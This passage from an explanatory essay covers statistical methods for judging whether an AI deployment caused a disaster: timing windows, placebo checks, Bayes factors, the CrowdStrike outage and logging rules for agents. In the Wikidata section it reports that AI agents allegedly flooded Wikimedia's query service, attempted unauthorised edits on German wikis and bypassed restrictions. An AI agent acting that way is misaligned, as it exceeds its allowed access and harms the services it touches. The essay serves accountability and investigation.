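If the analyst publishes all twelve results instead of only the corrected best one, readers can see which choices the best one depends on. The invented results below, for the same example, give the number of matches followed by the uncorrected p-value. The short list contains the five worst disasters, and the long list adds three smaller ones.

| Exposure date | Short list, 7 days | Short list, 14 days | Long list, 7 days | Long list, 14 days |
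|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 1 (73%) | 2 (76%) | 2 (58%) | 4 (55%) |
| First customers | 4 (1.1%) | 4 (14%) | 4 (8.8%) | 5 (28%) |
| General availability | 2 (33%) | 3 (43%) | 3 (27%) | 5 (28%) |

Only one of the twelve results is significant. Doubling the window doubles the coverage without adding a match on the short list. None of the three smaller disasters falls within seven days of a release to the first customers. Readers can therefore see that the claim depends on this particular combination of date, window and list.

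Methodologists call such a set of results a multiverse analysis. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each one. Researchers can also test the curve as a whole by counting how many specifications are significant on each shifted calendar. It would not be unusual for one specification in twelve to be significant.

But counting significant results can mislead. A company that wants to clear its product can hide a real effect by filling the table with specifications that could never have detected it, such as public release dates for a harm that could only have come from internal use. Every specification should therefore fit the route to harm described in the protocol. If only the first-customer date fits, researchers should drop the other two rows and correct for four specifications instead of twelve, provided that they named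 the route before they saw the matches.

### Dates and outcomes that should show nothing

A placebo date lets researchers check whether their method finds effects where there are none. In the grid study, they could pretend that every company switched on its assistant 90 days earlier than it did. If blackouts also rise after these false dates, the method is detecting something other than the assistants, such as a season of heavy maintenance.

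They can do the same with a harm that the AI system could not have caused, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. Bots, Belitser and colleagues (2025), in *Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables*, used one to check the link between Covid vaccines and myocarditis. They chose outer ear infections, which share some risk factors with myocarditis but have no known link to the vaccines. After the second Pfizer dose, the rate of myocarditis was 2.15 times the normal rate, while the rate of ear infections was exactly normal. So it is unlikely that patients simply had more infections, or saw doctors more often, in the weeks after vaccination.

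One check did find that ear infections were 9% more frequent than normal after the first Moderna dose, a statistically significant difference. An increase of that size could not explain a doubling of myocarditis, but it would be a reason to distrust a 10% increase. That check included 31,373 cases of ear infection, compared with 427 of myocarditis, so it could detect much smaller biases than the main analysis could.

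Bots and colleagues stress that a control outcome is of little use unless it is subject to the same distortions as the real outcome. For a study of AI and hospital hacking, thefts of laptops with patient records would be a better control than earthquakes, because American hospitals report these thefts to the same federal register as hacking. If reports of both rise after a model release, hospitals may just be checking their security more carefully.

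### Four studies of AI releases

Economists have used several of these tools to study bond yields, share prices, electricity supply and online reviews after AI releases. These outcomes provide plentiful daily data, whereas a study of disasters may have five cases. But the researchers also had to choose dates and windows, and their checks show how much those choices mattered.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied how interest rates on US government bonds moved around 47 model releases. He dated each release by the developer's announcement, because investors react to news. His window ran from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 after, to allow for leaks. For example, a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the launch.

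In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) asked whether better or cheaper models lead to more fake reviews on Trustpilot. For exposure dates, they used ten days in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released models or cut prices. They compared the seven days after each date with the seven days before, leaving out the date itself. They rejected windows of 10 or 14 days because other events would be more likely to interfere and some windows would overlap.

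*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) tests whether AI strains the power grid near data centres. The best exposure dates would have been the days when training began, but companies seldom disclose them. The researchers could verify training information for only four models and relied mainly on release dates.

| Study | Main result | What the checks showed |
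|---|---|---|
| Björkegren | Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones | The gap remained with windows of 30 days, and was smaller with five |
| Borri and colleagues | Around releases by leading developers, the shares most exposed to AI use gained 1.7% more over five days than the least exposed | The gap shrank to 0.9% after adjustment for other influences on prices |
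| Golden and colleagues | Power quality near data centres worsened by the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra outages a year | Random dates and places led them to rule out chance |
| Lerman and colleagues | The average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars, compared with verified ones | The two kinds of review followed similar trends before the dates |

The bond study shows that two reasonable lists of exposures can lead to different conclusions. An earlier paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi covered mostly closed models, whose weights are secret, and found that bond yields fell around releases. Björkegren confirmed this, but when he added open models, which anyone can download, the average effect across all releases was about zero.

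He also split the releases in other ways, including by model quality and by country, and found no consistent differences. Because he reports these attempts, readers can correct for them. If the split into open and closed was the best of five, its p-value of less than 0.01 becomes less than 0.05, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

Placebo dates revealed a problem with his statistical method. He drew random sets of dates 5,000 times and checked how often his 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer. They did so only 91% to 92% of the time, so the usual formula would have produced false positives 8% to 9% of the time instead of 5%. He could measure this only because he knew that nothing had happened on the placebo dates. When he used medians instead of averages, most of the rise after open releases was within the range that random dates produce. Less of the fall after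 closed releases was within that range.

Yields also started to move about seven trading days before the announcements. Leaks could explain that, but so could something unrelated that affects yields and tends to happen before releases. Comparing the announcements with random placebo dates can't show which explanation is right, because developers don't choose release dates at random.

For share prices, the most useful check was to remove the weeks of major releases. In the whole sample, the most exposed shares gained 0.60% a week more than the least exposed. Without those weeks, they still gained 0.34% a week more, so much of the difference arose when there was no major release to explain it. A test that covered only the days around releases would have overstated their effect.

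Of the four studies, the electricity study examines the outcome closest to a disaster, but its choice of date is the weakest. Training uses power before a model's release and customers' queries use power afterwards, so the release date falls between two exposures. Golden and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing several periods and using known training dates where they could. Placebo dates can show that release dates are special, but not whether the strain came from training or from use. More specific evidence comes from data centres with their own generators, where the effect on power quality reversed, as one would expect if the cause was demand for electricity from the grid.

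The fake-review study had 2.8 million reviews in its windows but only ten dates. Its margins of error account for similarities among reviews of the same company, but not for other events that could have affected unverified reviews at many companies in the same week, such as a change in Trustpilot's filters. For that risk, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to millions. The natural check would be to draw ten random dates repeatedly and see how often ratings fall by 0.017 stars.

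Lerman and colleagues also tested whether reviews became more similar, as they expected if AI was writing them. They found no significant rise in similarity, and no change in the number or length of reviews. The fall in ratings came from new models rather than price cuts, although a price cut should also help someone who buys fake reviews in bulk. The fall may well be real, but the evidence that AI wrote the reviews is weaker.

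### Does correction hide real links?

Someone worried about dangerous AI might object that a strict test guards against the less serious error. Because disasters are rare, a strict test will usually miss a real link, and people could die as a result. A false alarm might only embarrass the people who announced it.

The calculation supports the first part of the objection. Suppose AI releases triple the rate of disasters for seven days, and the windows again cover 23% of the year. With five disasters, at least four would have to fall inside the windows for the result to be significant. The table gives the chance of detecting the tripled rate.

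| Number of disasters | One test fixed in advance | Best of twelve, with the simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 2% |
| 30 | 84% | 60% |

*Comparison design and evaluation power in cohort and self-controlled case series designs* similarly concluded that detecting a small increase in risk from a vaccine takes many cases. A study of five disasters that finds no increase in risk is therefore almost no evidence that AI is safe, and a company that cites such a study as proof of safety is misusing it.

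Dropping the correction would not recover the lost information, though. It would make both real and false links easier to declare, and with five disasters nobody could tell which were real. Judging by the table, a better remedy is to choose one main test in advance, which removes most of the need for correction. Researchers can also collect more cases by including near misses, such as overloads that operators stopped in time, as long as the protocol defines them. If they must search across specifications, the permutation test loses less power than multiplying the p-value by the number of specifications, because it accounts for the overlap between them.

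The rest of the objection is about what people should do with a weak result, and no single threshold suits every decision. Suppose preserving the logs and having engineers read them costs $200,000, and finding a real fault would prevent $50 million of damage. The inquiry is worth its cost if the chance of finding a real fault is above 0.4%. A match with an uncorrected p-value of 8% could easily justify the inquiry, and so could a plausible way for the deployment to have caused the disaster, even without any statistics.

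Concluding that the AI system caused the disasters requires much more evidence, because a mistake does more harm and can leave the real danger in place. If the FAA had decided on the evening of 13 November that SMART was responsible, it could have switched the system off and stopped looking while the faulty equipment in Arkansas was still connected to its network.

Drug regulators already work in two stages. The Sentinel Initiative, the US programme that monitors the safety of medical products, has methods for scanning thousands of possible side effects at once while correcting for the number of comparisons. An alarm from such a scan justifies a closer study with its own protocol and preferably with new patients. An early warning system for AI could work the same way, requesting logs on weak evidence but assigning blame only on strong evidence. It would have to publish how many past alarms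 were not confirmed, so that people could judge how seriously to take a new one.

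## What can timing show about a single disaster that has already happened?

A study of sixty grid companies over two years is little use to people who suspect an AI system because of one past blackout. Writing a protocol after the blackout does not help them either. If an analyst wrote on 10 March that any blackout within fourteen days of the switch-on would count, the blackout of 9 March was certain to pass the test, so passing is no evidence that the AI system caused it. Even if a colleague who had not heard about the blackout chose the date and window, the analyst would still have picked this blackout and this AI system because they came close together, and nobody would have asked about a grid without a blackout.

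The permutation test can't provide strong evidence from a single disaster either. When the release calendar is shifted, the share of shifts that produce a match is just the share of the calendar the windows cover, which was 23% for twelve releases with separate seven-day windows. A test that counts matches therefore can't give one disaster a p-value below 0.23 in that example.

### What one match is worth

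An analyst can still work out how much the timing should change anyone's mind by calculating a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before considering the evidence) by the Bayes factor gives the odds after considering it.

Here the evidence is the date of the disaster. Take it as given that one blackout happened at some point in the year. Under the first hypothesis, the assistant caused it, and the lag was equally likely to be any number of days up to L. Each day in the window then has a probability of 1/L. Under the second, the blackout had nothing to do with the assistant and could have come on any day, so each day has a probability of 1/365. For a blackout inside the window:

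Bayes factor = (1/L) / (1/365) = 365/L

If the accuser would accept any of four well-separated exposure dates and has no reason to prefer one, the same probability is split evenly across four windows, so the factor is a quarter as large. The table starts from prior odds of 1 to 100 that the assistant was responsible.

| Longest lag, L (days) | Bayes factor, one date | Probability that the assistant did it | Bayes factor, four dates | Probability that the assistant did it |
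|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52 | 34% | 13 | 12% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 90 | 4.1 | 4% | 1.0 | 1% |

A match supports a vague hypothesis less than a precise one because more dates would have matched it. In the bottom right of the table, the four windows cover 360 days of the year, so a match barely changes the odds. If the hypothesis is that the system could have acted after any delay, a match does not change the odds at all, since the factor is 1 when L is 365.

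Real lags rarely have a sharp cutoff. If the probability of a lag falls exponentially with its length, and the average lag is ten days, the factor for a lag of t days is roughly 36.5e^(−t/10). That is 27 for a lag of three days and 1.8 for thirty. At sixty days it is 0.09, so the timing is evidence against the assistant having caused the blackout. The rival hypothesis may need adjusting too. The engineers' fourteen-day window gives a factor of 26, but if blackouts occur at three times their average rate in a stormy March, the factor falls to about 9.

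Choosing L after seeing the lag inflates the factor. An analyst who sees a lag of eight days and sets L to 8 gets a factor of 46, but would have set L to 20 if the lag had been twenty days. Across lags of one to ninety days, this analyst would claim probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/90, which add up to about 5.1. The probabilities of all the possible lags can't add up to more than 1, so the analyst has to divide by 5.1, which reduces the factor from 46 to 9.

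Someone who doesn't know L can divide the probability among several values beforehand. If they assign a third to each of 7, 30 and 90 days, a lag of eight days gives a factor of 5.4.

### Where the prior odds come from

The Bayes factor has to be multiplied by the prior odds, which depend on how often such an assistant causes a blackout compared with how often blackouts happen anyway. If one assistant in 100 causes a blackout and the grid averages one unrelated blackout a year, the prior odds are about 1 to 100. A match in the engineers' fourteen-day window raises the odds to 26 to 100, a 21% probability that the assistant caused the blackout. This agrees with the earlier example of 1,000 switch-ons, in which nearly four in five of the "significant" links were false.

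On a grid that has one unrelated blackout every ten years, the prior odds are about 1 to 10, and the same match gives a probability of 72%. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI systems, so sensible people can draw very different conclusions from the same lag. An analyst can at least publish the Bayes factor and the assumptions behind it, so that readers can apply it to their own prior odds.

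The prior odds also have to account for the number of releases the investigator checks. Suppose that, before checking any dates, an investigator puts the odds that one of the year's twelve major model releases caused a break-in at 1 to 10. If the twelve are equally suspect, each has odds of about 1 to 120. If one of them came out within the seven days before the break-in, the factor of 52 raises the probability that it was the cause to 30%. An accuser who ignored the other eleven would give that model prior odds of 1 to 10 and arrive at 84%.

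### Ruling a system out

Timing is much better at ruling out a system as the cause of a disaster than at showing that it was the cause. In the table, a match multiplies the odds that the system was the cause by at most 52, but a harm that began before the exposure multiplies them by zero, provided that both dates are right. A lag that is too short for a particular causal route also rules out that route. If a beginner would need months to make a biological weapon with a model's help, an attack two days after the model's release did not happen that way.

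Timing can rule out only the exposure that the analyst has dated. As the Medicare break-in showed, ruling out a public release does not rule out a company's unreleased models. To test those, an investigator needs the company's internal dates.

A partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May 2026 shows how easily a public date could mislead. The service lets anyone search Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation published *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) on 5 October, months after the outage. It states that agents the Foundation believes OpenAI operated sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service, and that this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage".

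The outage began on 7 May. According to tbreak, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. Outsiders can't use timing to clear the agents, even though the outage began four days before the first attempted edit. An agent can overload a database just by reading from it, and Wikimedia's statement does not give dates for the queries.

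A serious objection to using dates to rule out a model is that developers hold most of the internal dates. A company can publish a log that helps rule out its model and withhold one that doesn't. If the model was used only inside the company, outsiders can check the dates only through a legal order or an independent evaluator with access.

When an agent contacts someone else's computers, their owner may also have a record. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. On one of the German wikis, 98.5% of the suspected agent edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, and some of the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

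Records like these can't show that nothing happened earlier, so they are more useful to an accuser than to a company trying to clear itself. They can also take a lot of work to interpret. Wikimedia, for example, complained about the effort needed to work out whose agents had visited.

A developer who relies on timing to clear a model should therefore produce the log and let somebody independent check it. If the developer refuses, it is fair to conclude that timing has not cleared the model. The refusal doesn't prove that the model caused the disaster, since a company may withhold logs on legal advice or to protect its customers' data.

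### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Records that connect a particular action to the harm usually settle cases like these. One of the best-documented examples is the failure of 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, contains AI models, but the company describes the faulty content as separate from them. The case is useful here because CrowdStrike published a date for each step.

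Falcon consists of a program on each computer, called the sensor, and small content files that define what the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a type of file with 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every file of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the two files sent out on 19 July required a specific match in field 21, so the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

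The dates come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Version 7.11, with the hidden flaw, becomes generally available | 142 |
| 5 March | CrowdStrike tests the new type of file and sends out the first one | 136 |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more files go out and work as expected | 102 to 86 |
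| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more files go out, one of which triggers the flaw | 0 |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty update | – |

An analyst who counted from the sensor's release with a 30-day or even a 90-day window would have ruled out version 7.11 as a cause. The four earlier files would have looked like proof that this type of file was safe. Counting from the update of 19 July immediately identifies the July file as a cause, but it misses the February flaw, without which that file would have caused no crashes. The lags from these two causes to the crashes differed by 142 days.

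The pattern of affected machines narrowed down the cause further. A computer was at risk only if it ran Falcon version 7.11 or later on Windows, was online during those 78 minutes and received the file. Macs and Linux machines running Falcon were not affected.

Crash dumps, which are copies of part of a computer's memory at the moment it fails, then supplied the direct evidence. In the example that CrowdStrike published, Microsoft's debugging tool identifies Falcon's driver as the faulty module and gives the exact instruction that tried to read an invalid address. From there, engineers could trace the fault back to the missing value. They didn't have to rely on CrowdStrike's account alone, because Microsoft had already published an analysis of a crash dump. That account is also easier to believe than a denial would have been, because CrowdStrike was admitting its own mistake.

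### The missing link in the Wikidata outage

Wikimedia's engineers found direct evidence of what overloaded the query service but have not published evidence of who was behind it. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), an account of Wikimedia's incident report on the blog Novaknown, the outage lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 UTC on 11 May. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out.

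The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own working record, describes how they found the cause of the outage. They first blamed several scrapers, which are programs that copy data from websites in bulk, and limited their traffic. They had identified these scrapers from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued over the weekend. On Monday 11 May they searched the service's full logs and found another scraper that the sample had missed. When they applied a rule against it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

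That is good evidence that this scraper was keeping the service down. Blocking two sites had similarly ended the trouble in the flight stop. But the engineers did not name the scraper's operator in their record, and Novaknown reports that Wikimedia has not said whether it belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified that its agents contributed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

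Many other bots could have caused the outage. Scrapers had already brought the service down in January, and Wikimedia reported in 2025 that bots accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. If scrapers cause outages fairly often, the activity of OpenAI's agents in the same month is only weak evidence that they caused this one. The agents could also have added to the load without being the scraper that kept the service down, which is consistent with Wikimedia's wording that they "may have contributed".

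Wikimedia's and OpenAI's records could together settle whether OpenAI's agents caused the outage. Wikimedia knows the pattern of requests that identified the scraper and the hours when they arrived, and OpenAI should know which requests its agents sent. If the requests match, the month of the outage no longer matters as evidence. If OpenAI's logs show that its agents had stopped querying the service by 9 May, they could not have kept it down until 11 May.

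### What the logs should contain

Several groups have proposed what companies should record so that investigators can make such comparisons. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and suggests that both the organisation deploying the agent and the provider of each tool could keep them. If both do, an investigator can check the dates in one set of logs against the other.

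Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used, so that investigators can use them. They note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a longer list that includes every tool call with its parameters, the results, and the plans the agent considered and rejected. It also recommends protection against tampering, which would make it harder for a developer to change an inconvenient date.

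Fixing an exposure date takes a dated history of changes to the system, not only a log of what the agent did. CrowdStrike could publish its chronology because it had such a history. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to an agent's tasks and permissions among the things to preserve, along with later modifications to the system and the procedures for approving them. An entry recording that an agent was given permission to move power without human approval would show the day from which it could have caused a disaster that way.

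Investigators also need to know which version of a model was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act points towards a need for "model version attestation", a way to prove which version was running, but that the act does not yet define one. This proof would have been useful after the silent update to GPT-4o.

The act protects some evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) observes, the article requiring the investigation doesn't specify any records to base it on. A company could therefore comply and still have no useful records to examine.

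*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that extensive logs take up storage and can conflict with the data-protection principle that organisations should hold as little personal data as possible. It also notes that text planted to mislead an agent may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. Logging only a sample of requests saves space but can miss the entry that matters. If one request in 128 is logged at random, a program that sends 100 requests has a 46% chance of leaving no trace, even if each request is demanding enough to slow the whole service. It seems sensible to keep full logs for a few months and then delete most of them. Some incidents in 2026 came to light only months later, which suggests that a few weeks would be too short.

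*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, found that investigators can often trace how a user's request led, through the agent's reasoning, to the use of a tool. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, so even a complete log of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation of the agent's behaviour. In the grid example, investigators might prove from a log that the assistant recommended the fatal switch and that an operator followed the recommendation, but not why the assistant made it. Proof of the recommendation and the operator's response is usually enough to decide whether the assistant contributed to the blackout.

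### Testing the suspicion on later deployments

If the logs no longer exist, the analyst can still treat the suspicion as a prediction about companies that have not yet switched the assistant on. The analyst has to leave the blackout of 9 March out of the count, because the hypothesis came from it.

Suppose twenty more companies are about to switch on the same version, and each averages one blackout a year. By chance, about 0.8 blackouts would occur in the fourteen days after the twenty switch-ons, and three or more would be significant at the 5% level. If the assistant causes a blackout at one company in five, the analyst has an 88% chance of seeing at least three. If it causes a blackout at only one company in a hundred, the chance is 7%.

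A result with no blackouts is informative in the same uneven way. After twenty switch-ons without a blackout, the odds that the assistant harms one company in five are about 87 times lower, but the odds that it harms one in a hundred have fallen by less than a fifth. The test can show that the assistant is not very dangerous, but testing for a rare fault would take hundreds of companies.

The test works only while the suspected system stays the same, and a responsible company will fix it or shut it down. CrowdStrike added a missing check to its sensor's code on 25 July 2024, six days after the crashes, and then stopped creating the kind of file that had triggered the flaw, so nobody could have used its later updates to test the original suspicion. The same will often be true of an AI model, since it would be wrong to keep a possibly dangerous system running just to collect cases.

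Engineers can then try to reproduce the failure. In the grid case, they could run a saved version of the assistant 1,000 times on the data it received on 9 March and count how often it recommends overloading the line. They would repeat the test with data from ordinary days for comparison. A high count for 9 March would show that the assistant could make the error under those conditions, but only the log or the operator could confirm that it did so that day.
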